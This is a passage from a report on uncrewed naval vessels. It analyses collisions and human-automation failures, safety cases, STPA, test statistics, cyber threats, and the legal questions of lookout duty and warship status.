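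The remedy depends on whether a person or the software sent the command. If somebody pressed the wrong button, the Navy should examine why the console allowed an engine start during a tow. If the software sent the command by itself, retraining the operators would not fix the problem. In either case, a physical switch on the drone that isolates the engine from remote commands would have protected the towing crew. Setting the engine to neutral did not protect them, because a command could still change the setting.

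In July, during another test, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side at high speed, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the boats as built by Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive judged from the footage that the stalled boat was a Corsair and the other a GARC.

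Evidence about the cause is much weaker than evidence about the collision. In the Reuters report carried by TRT World, the explanation for both accidents comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Two other unnamed people said the Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software that controlled some of the boats. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety.

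If the anonymous explanation is right, the collision illustrates an integration problem that comes with buying hulls and autonomy software from different firms. A boat's own system might correctly register that its engine has stopped while the software directing the group still treats the boat as moving. The failure could also have been simpler, since a stalled boat is an ordinary obstacle that the second boat's collision avoidance should have detected, whatever caused the stall. Without knowing whether collision avoidance was on, nobody outside the programme can tell whether it failed.

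The GARC's maker quotes the boat's range at a speed of 22 knots, at which it covers 200 metres in about 18 seconds. People busy diagnosing one boat cannot be expected to notice and stop another in that time. A group of boats should therefore have a rule that when one fails, the others slow down or stop until someone confirms what has happened.

### Steering control on USS John S. McCain

A full bridge team can also lose track of what a ship's automation is doing. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors.

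The destroyer had a computerised system that let several stations on the bridge control the rudder and the engines. Shortly before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble managing both course and speed. He ordered a second sailor, at the lee helm station next to the helmsman, to take over speed control. During the change, the crew also transferred steering to the lee helm without realising it.

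The helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect, so he reported that he had lost steering, but the steering worked from the other station. The rudder had returned to centre when control moved, and because the helmsman had been using a little right rudder to hold the course, the ship began to turn left.

The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the controls for the two propellers were no longer linked, and the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the port propeller. The starboard propeller stayed at a higher speed, which tightened the turn to the left. The crew took about three minutes to understand enough of the problem to regain control, too late to avoid the tanker.

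In its 2019 report, the NTSB blamed the Navy's ineffective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also criticised the bridge team for losing situation awareness and failing to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which included warning nearby ships. The steering system was in a backup manual mode that let someone at one station take control without the agreement of anyone at the other. The NTSB recommended that such destroyers use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, and called for better training and for controls that follow established design standards. The Navy later decided to return from touchscreen to physical throttles.

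Training and design are both convincing explanations. A well-trained crew might have checked the other station within seconds, and the displays showed which station had the steering. The design also made it easy to transfer steering by accident and hard for the helmsman to recognise that this had happened. If the transfer had required his agreement, he would have known about it before his wheel stopped working.

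A less serious version of the same mistake happened on the Jack Edwards, a civilian supply ship, in Guyana in March 2024. While trying to start the ship's thrusters, the second mate accidentally took navigation control from the chief mate for 57 seconds. The ship collided with a cargo ship, injuring two of the supply ship's crew. The officers had also heard frequent steering alarms during the voyage and been told they were normal (The Maritime Executive, 2026). The NTSB put much of the blame on the crew's acceptance of the worsening steering system, so the accidental transfer was only part of the cause.

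### Airliners and fighters mistaken for attackers

Misjudging what a machine has detected can kill more people than a mistake about who is steering. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

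The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings, which Navy investigators later analysed, show the aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air route, but members of the operations-room team reported that it was descending and speeding up. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

The airliner was misidentified partly because an operator reported a military transponder code. Aircraft transponders answer a ship's radio query with a code, and military and civilian codes differ. The investigators thought the reported code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military traffic, because the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner took off. They also thought that stress and the expectation of an attack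 had led people to unintentionally distort what they read.

The display made the altitude mistake easier to make because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An operator had to read its altitude from a small panel, remember it, and compare it with a later reading. The admiral who reviewed the investigation recommended looking at ways to show climb or descent on the large screens.

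This accident partly supports two opposing arguments about automation. Software could have prevented it with a simple calculation that flagged the contradiction between "descending" and the recorded altitude. But software that treated the military code as correct might have recommended firing with more confidence. It would have been safer for software to point out that the evidence conflicted and leave the captain to decide whether he could risk waiting.

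In the Red Sea in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 fighters from the American carrier Harry S. Truman and shot one down. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation found that the cruiser's team had mistaken the jets for incoming anti-ship missiles. Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing missiles and drones at ships in the area for more than a year.

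The investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. They also criticised the lack of joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, and faulted others in the operations room for not challenging the mistake forcefully. CBS News' *2 Navy ships collide in the Caribbean Sea, resulting in minor injuries* attributes the carrier group's series of accidents during that deployment partly to the high-stress environment.

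Gettysburg's crew had displays and software that had improved over the decades since Vincennes, but under threat they still mistook friendly aircraft for an attack. Nobody knows how many correct identifications those improvements made possible, so the case does not show that they achieved nothing. It is better evidence that equipment cannot replace knowledge of what one's own forces are doing, which a team builds partly by training together.

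### The cases compared

| Accident | What the machine was doing | Who was monitoring | What was missing | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, 2024 | Moving during a test, with collision avoidance off | A reduced crew in another boat | Any automatic response to traffic | Observers who could stop the vessel in time |
| Lake Erie, 2024 | Holding position | One pilot at home, passively | The pilot's camera view; AIS and radar on the yacht | A proper lookout |
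| California tow, 2025 | Under tow, with the engine in neutral and autonomy off | Test staff and the towing crew | A warning that the engine would start | Isolation of the engine from commands |
| California collision, 2025 | One boat stalled, another moving fast | Test staff diagnosing the stalled boat | Possibly the stalled boat's status, in the other software | Avoidance of a stationary obstacle |
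| John S. McCain, 2017 | Carrying out orders from two control stations | A full bridge team | The helmsman's knowledge of which station had the steering | Agreement before a transfer of control |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Tracking an airliner correctly | A full operations-room team | The captain's knowledge that it was climbing | A check of spoken reports against the data |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Tracking friendly aircraft | A full operations-room team | Recognition that the tracks were American jets | A challenge from others in the team |

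The accidents with uncrewed vessels happened during a test, a hold, a tow and fault-finding, which people may regard as routine, and not during complicated route planning or an attack. Operators are likely to relax during routine activities, and engineers are more likely to have switched something off. Commanders should therefore ask which protections remain active in each mode, including modes in which the vessel is supposed to do nothing.

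People often had to replace a missing technical safeguard without the view, time or controls they needed. Assigning a pilot to the watch, for example, gives no protection if the cameras are off. People were relied on in this way in Baltimore and on Lake Erie. The DriX survey in the Gulf of Maine was nearly another example two months later, when the team had switched off obstacle avoidance and its staff disagreed about how to respond to a lobster boat.

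In several cases the information existed but didn't reach the person who needed it. Aegis had the airliner's altitude, the destroyer's displays indicated which station had the steering, and the SP-48 had cameras. Adding sensors would have helped less than making the existing information obvious. More sensors might even have done harm on the Vincennes, where the crew already had more readings than it could compare.

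The accidents fit the research on monitoring better than the research on takeovers. None of the four uncrewed accidents is known to have happened after the system suddenly prompted an operator to take control, which is the situation much of the debate about autonomy concerns. On Lake Erie the vessel never alerted its pilot because its system couldn't detect the danger. This resembles the submarine experiments, in which people could still do the work by hand but often failed to notice that the software had gone wrong. The McCain's crew did have to regain control suddenly, but only because they misunderstood controls that were working.

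### Why there is no accident rate

These seven cases can help identify what to check, but they can't establish how dangerous uncrewed vessels are, because there is no public count of the hours they operate. By August 2025 BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs, according to The Maritime Executive. If 100 boats had each run for 50 hours in the preceding year, the two California accidents would amount to one accident per 2,500 hours, but at 500 hours each the rate would be one per 25,000.

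Even an exact count of hours would leave a wide range of plausible accident rates. With two accidents, a standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number in a similar period runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the highest plausible rate is about 30 times the lowest.

The cases also cannot show whether uncrewed vessels are more dangerous than crewed ones. Poor lookouts cause collisions between crewed vessels too. NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* describes one involving a fully crewed government ship. A fair comparison would have to use similar vessels in similar waters, because a 16-foot research boat and a destroyer face very different risks.

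A related weakness is that the table contains only accidents, so how often a pattern appears in it doesn't show whether that pattern adds risk. Suppose operators monitor passively during 80% of the hours that vessels spend holding position, and 80% of the accidents in that mode happen under passive monitoring. Passive monitoring would then appear in most of those accidents without making one any more likely. Experiments and the details of each case do give good reasons to think that passive monitoring adds risk.

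Near misses would help because they are more common than accidents, but most go unpublished. The DriX encounter is public only because the team included it in conference slides. Authorities don't always even know where uncrewed vessels are operating. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* reports that the Coast Guard found several operations in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports that nobody had coordinated beforehand with the Captains of the Port, the Coast Guard officers responsible for those areas.

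Missing recordings also make accidents harder to learn from. The SP-48's video recording was off, and the Jack Edwards did not log its steering alarms. After the cutter collision, the NTSB recommended that the Coast Guard fit its cutters with voyage data recorders, which save bridge audio and data from the ship's instruments. The Vincennes had kept its Aegis data, so investigators could compare what the crew reported with what the system had measured. Control stations for uncrewed vessels should keep similar records, including what was on the operator's screen, because the vessel's own log cannot establish what the operator saw.

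CHIRP wants regulators to collect and share safety data on USVs. For a navy, the most useful figures would be operating hours in each mode, collisions, near misses and operator interventions. An enemy could learn something about a fleet's activity from total hours, but a navy could keep those secret and still publish accidents and interventions per thousand hours.

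## Showing that a team is safe enough to deploy

There is no reliable public accident rate for uncrewed vessels, so a navy has to justify deploying one in some other way. Engineers usually write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When people and software share the work, the argument has to cover both. If the software passes the hardest 1% of encounters to an operator, the safety case needs evidence that the operator can handle them.

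### What a safety case contains

Suppose a navy wants one operator ashore to supervise a small survey boat in a bay. Its safety case might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Surveying one bay by day, with one operator for one boat |
| Limits | Visibility over two nautical miles, waves under one metre, speed up to eight knots, a working link |
| Hazards | Sensors miss a kayak; the operator wrongly believes that collision avoidance is on |
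| Safeguards | Collision avoidance, the operator, the speed limit, a boundary the boat cannot cross |
| Evidence | Sea trials, simulations, tests of operators |
| Remaining risk | A small chance of hitting a kayak in sun glare, which the navy must accept or reduce further |

The operating limits matter because a trial in calm daylight gives little reason to trust the boat at night. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), Britain's main policy on military AI, requires projects to define where and how an AI component will operate and to constrain its behaviour, for example by area, time or function. It also requires them to analyse how people and software divide the work in every mode, partly to provide evidence for safety cases.

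The policy sets no maximum failure rate. Projects must set their own targets and show that they meet them, with confidence that matches the risk. Where AI replaces an existing method, performing at least as well as that method may be enough. For the survey boat, the comparison would be a crewed boat doing the same work, but its crew may never have recorded their near misses.

Machine learning makes it harder to show that a team is safe. Engineers can trace a requirement for ordinary software to the code that meets it, but a trained model has no line of code for "keep clear of sailing boats". The Ministry of Defence therefore requires engineers to demonstrate that the training method and data together achieve the intent of the requirement.

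### Hazards with no failed part

Traditional hazard analysis mostly looks for components that can break. It can miss accidents in which every component works, such as the USS John S. McCain collision, when the steering worked but was controlled from a station the helmsman wasn't using. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, examines how people and software control a system and the model of it that each relies on. Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones interviewed people in the autonomous shipping industry for *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* (2025), and the interviewees wanted a standard risk assessment similar to STPA.

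The method has four steps:

1. Decide which losses and hazards to prevent.
2. Map who or what gives each order, and what information comes back.
3. Ask when it would be unsafe to give an order, to omit it, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each of these could happen, including how a person or program could come to believe something false.

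### When the operator wrongly thinks collision avoidance is on

For the survey boat, the loss to prevent is a collision that injures someone. The hazard is that the boat approaches another vessel while neither its software nor its operator is acting to avoid a collision. The operator can steer the boat and switch collision avoidance on or off, and the boat reports its position, nearby traffic and its current mode. The unsafe omission is the operator failing to steer clear because they expect the software to do it.

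Analysts then ask how an attentive operator could make this mistake. In each of these cases, the equipment works as its designers intended:

| How the false belief arises | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|
| The previous operator switched the function off to stay on a survey line and forgot to mention it | The new operator must confirm the mode before taking control |
| The boat restarts with the function off by default | The boat stays stopped until the operator selects a mode |
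| The console shows "available", which the operator reads as "active" | Different words and colours for the two states |
| The link drops, and the console keeps showing the last mode it received | The display changes to "unknown" after ten seconds without an update |
| Someone at a second control station switches the function off | Both stations must agree to the change |

The boat also needs protection in case the operator is still mistaken. With avoidance off, it could still detect traffic and raise alarms, and limit its speed to five knots. Switching avoidance back on automatically after 15 minutes would be riskier, because the boat could turn unexpectedly while people were lifting it out of the water.

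Next, the navy estimates the remaining risk. Suppose operators are wrong about the mode on 1 watch in 200, a dangerous encounter occurs on 1 in 10 of those watches, and 1 in 5 of those encounters ends in a collision. That is one collision per 10,000 watches, or about one every five and a half months for 20 boats with three watches a day each. If the alarm and speed limit reduced the share of encounters that end in a collision to 1 in 50, the interval would rise to about four and a half years.

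STPA doesn't supply these probabilities, and analysts using it find only the causes they think of. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if they are independent, but busy water could both make a dangerous encounter more likely and distract the operator from checking the mode.

### What a clean test record proves

If a boat fails in a share *p* of encounters, its chance of completing *n* independent encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

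(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 encounters without a failure, the navy can claim only that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is a single failure.

Suppose the boat has 20 encounters a day that require a response. A trial of 300 encounters would then take 15 days. A boat that fails in 1% of encounters has about a 5% chance of passing that trial, and in service it would fail about once every five days. Reaching 30,000 encounters would take one boat about four years, or ten identical boats five months.

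The encounters must also represent the intended use. If 290 of the 300 were with merchant ships and only ten with fishing boats, the upper bound for fishing boats would be about 26%, and the navy would have little evidence that the boat was safe enough to send to a fishing ground. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires tests across the whole intended range of conditions, at the boundaries of that range, and with inputs outside it.

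Tests of operators have the same limit. If 30 operators all notice in a simulator that collision avoidance is off, up to about 10% of similar operators might still miss it.

A safety case for sailing with nobody aboard should count each intervention by a safety crew during trials as a failure, unless engineers can show that the vessel would have stayed safe without it. Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy* reports that safety staff aboard the US Navy's large Overlord USVs disabled them 13 times during tests in the Pacific. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of encounters or hours.

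### What simulation adds

A simulator can run 30,000 encounters far faster than a boat can meet them at sea, and it can include encounters too dangerous to stage. Engineers can change one detail at a time, such as the other vessel's speed, to find where the software begins to turn too late. But the 3/*n* rule applies only to the simulated world. If the simulated radar detects small boats at four miles and the real one at two, 30,000 runs without a failure are weak evidence of how the software will handle small boats at sea.

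One way to check a simulator is to recreate real trials in it and compare how closely the vessels pass. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, rejected one test plan and one test master plan in fiscal year 2025, both of which lacked the resources to check that their simulations were valid (*FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). According to the Ministry of Defence, AI can also respond to features of artificial data that a person would not use. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise simulated boats by their unnaturally clean edges.

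A simulation with a real operator also has to run in real time, so 30,000 ten-minute encounters would take 5,000 hours. Engineers can replace the operator with a model of human reaction times, but they need evidence that it matches the reactions of a tired person near the end of a watch.

### Why evidence goes out of date

A software update can improve one behaviour and damage another, so the Ministry of Defence requires engineers to test both old and new behaviours after an update. If the survey boat receives new navigation software every three months, each version will have only about 1,800 encounters at sea, enough to support a claim of about 1 in 600. Engineers can still use some evidence from before a change. For example, a change to the operator's display invalidates earlier tests of whether operators notice a mode change, but not measurements of the hull's turning circle.

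This conflicts with the pressure to develop vessels quickly. GAO favours repeated cycles of design, testing and delivery for the US Navy's robotic systems, because fixing requirements early had slowed the work. Each cycle changes the system from the version tested earlier, so the Navy would need a large set of tests it could repeat automatically. The audit examined leadership, purchasing and experiments, and did not assess whether the vessels were safe.

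The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, a summary of the audit, adds that the Navy's new scheme for medium USVs leaves developers to produce a working vessel without upfront Navy research money. The Navy may depend more on developers' own test records as a result. British teams buying AI must require suppliers to show they are competent to deliver it with enough confidence for its intended use.

New waters can change the traffic, radar clutter and waves at once. An enemy weakens the evidence further by choosing the situations most likely to fool the vessel. The 3/*n* rule no longer applies because those situations are not a random sample of ordinary traffic. A navy can have people try to deceive the vessel in trials, which may expose weaknesses but won't give a failure rate for war.

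### Monitors, limits and safe states

Since tests can't cover everything, engineers add safeguards that work while the vessel is operating. One is a runtime monitor, a fairly simple program that checks a more complicated one. On the survey boat, it could block any heading that leads within 200 metres of another vessel or outside the bay. Engineers can examine a few such rules more thoroughly than a trained model. But if the monitor and the planner use the same sensors, neither will react to a kayak that those sensors miss.

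The Ministry of Defence requires monitoring of both the AI's performance and whether conditions are still within its approved limits. For important or risky decisions, it recommends an additional check by an expert. A team preparing to clear a mine has time for this check, but a warfare officer with 35 seconds to respond to a missile probably doesn't.

When conditions exceed the limits, the vessel needs a safe state. Interviewees in a study by Palbar Misas and colleagues suggested stopping to hold position, anchoring, handing control to a remote operator or replacing the vessel with another. Anchoring requires suitable depth, and remote control requires a communications link and an available operator. The safety case should therefore specify a safe state for each part of the route.

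Restricting the operating area gives a boat fewer chances to fail. With the same 1% failure rate, a boat that has two encounters a day fails about every 50 days instead of every five. The navy could start in quiet water and extend the area as evidence builds, but it would then need five months to record 300 encounters.

British policy also requires users to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until the right authority has reviewed it. A commander who has no other way to search a channel will find this hard, so the navy should plan beforehand how to manage without the system.

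### When manual fallback is impossible

Many safety cases can include manual control as a last safeguard, but only if people can use it. If controlling a damaged power system by hand takes six people and the watch has three, a written procedure gives little protection, and a timed drill would expose the problem. The Ministry of Defence considers it essential for training to include difficult cases that force people to fall back on other ways of working.

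Future warships may have no manual mode for crews to practise. Tate and Cooke list cost, complexity and smaller crews among the possible reasons. They expect the loss of manual mode to require different approaches to safety, recovery and security, and to change how the Royal Navy thinks about a ship's ability to survive damage.

A much simpler automatic controller, with its own power supply, could partly replace a skilled crew on a damaged ship by holding a steady course and speed. Designers could also divide the machinery into sections that run independently. Either measure might bring the ship out of danger, but neither would do everything a skilled crew could, so the safety case would have to include the extra risk of losing the ship.

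### Cyber attacks and false positions

Palbar Misas and colleagues at the University of Plymouth interviewed 76 people in 2024. The attacks participants mentioned most often were false satellite navigation signals and jamming. All but one thought the consequences of an attack would be at least as serious as on a crewed ship. Their main worry was that an attacker could take over the steering and propulsion, then cause a collision, run the vessel aground or block a narrow channel. Some added that an attack on a control centre could affect a whole fleet. The interviews collected opinions, and only four participants came from navies, so the study is better evidence of which hazards to consider than of how likely those hazards are.

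An attack can also defeat several safeguards at once. If two position sensors each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail at the same time 0.01% of the time. But if they depend on the same satellites, one false signal may mislead both, so a second satellite receiver adds much less protection than it would if the failures were independent.

The interviewees' main defence was to compare readings from different kinds of equipment, including inertial navigation, which estimates position from the vessel's measured movement. That estimate drifts, so it is better at exposing a large, sudden error than a small one. Radar ranges to charted landmarks and depth measurements provide further checks. If the positions differ by 600 metres, the vessel could slow down, keep farther from hazards and alert its operator.

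Operators may struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary fault, and participants wanted training in this. The first response can often be the same for both: operators stop relying on the doubtful position, make the vessel safe and check its position by another method. Cyber specialists can then look for the cause. Participants also wanted a procedure for taking manual control, but this could do harm if an attacker controls the control centre sending the orders. The vessel therefore needs at least one safe state that doesn't depend on that centre.

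Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and check compliance, cover parts of this problem. Their international association has two sets of requirements, E26 for the cyber resilience of new ships and E27 for onboard systems and equipment. DNV, one of the societies, includes responses to cyber attacks in its 2022 competence standard for remote operators. The societies developed these standards mainly for commercial shipping, so a navy would have to decide which parts to adopt. The Ministry of Defence requires projects to analyse how an enemy might cause wrong outputs or tamper with training data, and to include those risks in the relevant safety cases.

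### What officials have found

Britain's Ministry of Defence set its requirements while many of the supporting tools were still in development, so it calls its policy "the aiming point or ideal end state". Under the policy, projects that cannot yet comply fully should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. By 2025 each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, but the appointments don't show how many systems comply.

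In the United States, DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it reported for fiscal 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the lower ratings included using systems before operational tests, testing versions that differed from those in service, and relying on poor simulations. These figures cover many kinds of military equipment, and the annual report has no separate chapter on any uncrewed vessel programme.

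The closest case is the Littoral Combat Ship's minehunting package, which includes a USV that can search with sonar or sweep for mines. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* reports that the US Navy did no operational testing of the package in fiscal 2025. DOT&E could not determine whether the whole package was effective because it lacked data on the helicopter systems, but it repeated its 2022 finding that the uncrewed sweeping system was "not operationally suitable".

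The testers also did not have enough data to judge how well the package would survive a cyber attack. The Navy had allowed a security test aboard one ship, but the test was too narrow, and the programme office did not intend to conduct the full evaluation. In June 2025 the navy secretary nevertheless certified that the package, with other minehunting units, met the Navy's needs in the Middle East and could replace older minehunters there. The Navy may have had good operational reasons for this, but the certification does not replace the missing test evidence.

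Problems can begin in test planning. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found that Navy policy does not ensure consistent participation in the teams that plan vessel tests, and called for more involvement by the vessels' users. For an uncrewed vessel, these include the operators, who may know to ask for a test in which the mode changes just before a 3 a.m. handover.

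## Who is responsible for navigation and weapons

A safety case records the risk that a navy has accepted, but somebody must still answer for it if a vessel sinks a fishing boat or fires at the wrong target. An armed uncrewed vessel has two chains of responsibility. The chain for navigation runs from the person who keeps the lookout and steers, through the master or commanding officer, to the state whose flag the vessel flies. The chain for weapons runs from the person who could stop the shot, through the commander who authorised it, to the same state.

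Different people can be responsible for navigation and weapons. On the Royal Navy boat, for example, one person pilots while another runs the onboard systems. The COLREGs govern how a naval vessel avoids other vessels, while the law of war and each government's policies govern when it may fire.

### Lookout and good seamanship

The COLREGs apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships, and do not specifically rule out uncrewed ones, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020). Two of the duties they impose are especially difficult for a vessel to meet with nobody aboard.

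Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times. The vessel must also use any other means that suit the conditions, to allow a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision.

Rule 2, on good seamanship, holds owners, masters and crews responsible for neglecting any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the special circumstances require. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping* describes the difficulty of automating such a subjective standard. For example, an officer who sees children learning to sail may slow down and pass much farther away than usual, because a beginner could turn the wrong way. Software would do this only if its designers had anticipated the situation or it had learned to handle a similar one.

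A remote watchkeeper can supply that judgement if the picture ashore is good enough. In *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy describe a controller who has an electronic chart, instrument readings and sometimes cameras and sound sensors. A controller can therefore see and hear from a distance, but keeping the lookout "at all times" is harder. A link that works 99% of the time is down for about 14 minutes a day, during which a boat at 20 knots travels nearly five nautical miles. The software aboard has to keep the lookout during those minutes.

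### Are drone boats under way unlawful?

In July 2026, Swanson reported on a study by a US Coast Guard officer who argued that uncrewed vessels fail to keep the watch that the rules require. Drone boats that are under way are unlawful "by definition", according to the headline. A vessel is under way whenever it is not anchored, tied up or aground, so the claim also covers drifting boats.

A U.S. Naval Institute article makes the same argument in detail. According to the article, the text of Rule 5 does not plainly require anyone to be aboard, but the maritime community reads "proper lookout" as a trained person who is physically present. Standard seamanship manuals treat cameras and microphones as supplements to that person. The article also argues that current communication links are too unreliable for a continuous remote lookout.

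It supports this reading with court cases. In 1872 the US Supreme Court said the lookout's duty was of the "highest importance". In 1978 a US appeals court held that failing to post a lookout when conditions required one broke a statutory duty. An English judge, ruling on a 2007 collision, said that ships with modern navigational aids still needed a good visual lookout.

The opposing reading is that Rule 5 specifies what a lookout must achieve but not where the lookout must be. The court cases are weak evidence against this reading because they concerned ships whose crews failed to look. The courts did not have to decide whether someone watching good cameras from shore could satisfy the rule.

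The Coast Guard's own practice also fits the opposing reading. It used six uncrewed Saildrones on the Great Lakes from April to November 2026, and MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) reports that people in control centres piloted them remotely around the clock. The NTSB's advice after the Lake Erie collision fits this reading too, because the agency would be unlikely to call for better remote monitoring if every remote lookout were unlawful.

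"Unlawful by definition" seems too strong, even though one agency's practice does not settle the law and an investigator's advice does not bind a court. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a boat breaks Rule 5 whenever its sensors, link and watchkeeper together cannot make a full appraisal. Many small USVs may fail that test in fog or heavy traffic.

The answer affects who pays after a collision. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, most USVs count as ordinary power-driven vessels and must give way like any other. The normal delay in remote control would not make one "not under command", a category for vessels that cannot manoeuvre because of exceptional circumstances. American law lets people sue the government for damage caused by a public vessel, and a missing lookout will probably count against the Navy unless it proves that the lapse did not cause the collision.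 The other vessel may share the blame. In a 1914 case, a towboat had no proper lookout in poor visibility, but the steamship it met was also careless, so the court divided the damages equally.

Foreign navies can also use this argument. China said it had acted to protect navigation when it seized an American underwater drone in 2016, and the article reports that Iran used the same reasoning when it took the Navy's USV in 2022. The article recommends new international rules, which might require an all-round infrared camera and microphones to detect other ships' sound signals.

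### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains that the code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

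The international safety code for autonomous ships will not apply to warships. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) bases this on an advanced draft of the code, which followed the exemption for warships in the main treaty on ship safety. A navy can still borrow from the code, and will increasingly meet merchant ships that follow it.

The code clearly states that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when ashore, but it is less clear about everyone else's responsibility. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records a decision that the code did not yet need separate provisions on delegating the master's duties. The code lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, which helps the case for remote watchkeeping. One delegation objected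 that nobody had enough experience of such centres to decide this.

Friedman finds a contradiction in the draft, which defines an autonomous ship by its ability to operate without human interaction but also requires human oversight. For a navy, this is mostly a matter of wording, since a vessel can steer itself for hours while a named person remains responsible for it. But that person also needs a way to intervene, which may not be possible when the vessel is submerged or its communications are jammed.

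### American guidance, published and unpublished

The US Coast Guard has been slower. Rear Admiral Jason Tama told Congress in December 2025 that nearly all of its laws and rules for commercial shipping assume seafarers are aboard, according to MarineLink's *US Subcommittee Mulls Technology* (2025). Swanson reports that the NTSB named two policies the Coast Guard had drafted but not published by October 2026: a circular on best practices, drafted in September 2020, and an instruction on autonomous and remote-controlled vessels, in draft since July 2021.

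The U.S. Coast Guard did publish shorter guidance in June 2026. *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* tells its local officers to ask operators how a vessel will comply with the COLREGs, especially on lookout, how the operators are trained, and what happens if communications fail. The officers can restrict an operation until they have assessed the risk. The guidance creates no binding rules, although the COLREGs remain binding.

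It also exempts public vessels, including the Navy's, and NOAA research craft up to 35 feet long. The small NOAA vessel in the Lake Erie collision would therefore be exempt, although local officers could still act on an immediate danger.

### Whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and bears marks showing its nationality. It must also have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The United States has not joined the convention but treats many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

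Warship status gives a ship sovereign immunity, which protects it from seizure and from other states' jurisdiction, and the right to carry out belligerent acts in wartime, such as attacking, laying mines and enforcing a blockade. A state can claim immunity without calling a vessel a warship, because other government ships on non-commercial service have it too. Schmitt and Goddard describe how the American government called the underwater drone that China took in 2016 a "sovereign immune vessel". China returned the drone after five days, so the incident did not settle the legal question.

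The US Navy's legal handbook, last updated in March 2022, states that a warship's commanding officer and crew do not have to be aboard. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, by the Chinese research group SCSPI, quotes the handbook's instruction that an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) must either be designated a warship before it fights or be launched from a warship as an extension of it. SCSPI objects that declaring a drone a warship does not make it one.

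Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), in *The Warship’s Remote Operator*, defend the American position based on the definition's purpose. Both are US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity. They trace the definition to a 1907 treaty, which they say included officers and crews to keep warships under state control and military discipline. A remote officer and crew can serve that purpose. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* adds that several countries' military doctrine allows a commander to be away from the action and does not require them to make every decision.

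This argument is persuasive for a USV that a naval crew supervises continuously. It is less persuasive for a vessel out of contact for days, because "manned" would refer to people who cannot affect what the vessel does. The plain wording also favours the critics, because nobody could man a ship from another continent in 1907.

Cheema and Sarandinaki discuss two large USVs, Ranger and Mariner, that reportedly carried civilian master mariners. Civilians can command naval auxiliaries, the support ships that refuel and supply a fleet, but these ships may not carry out belligerent acts. News reports also described a red button that stopped the vessel and returned manual control to the person aboard. If a civilian can overrule the naval officer ashore, it is hard to argue that the officer is fully in command. The cautious solution is to replace the civilian with a commissioned officer, or leave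 nobody aboard, before the vessel takes part in hostilities.

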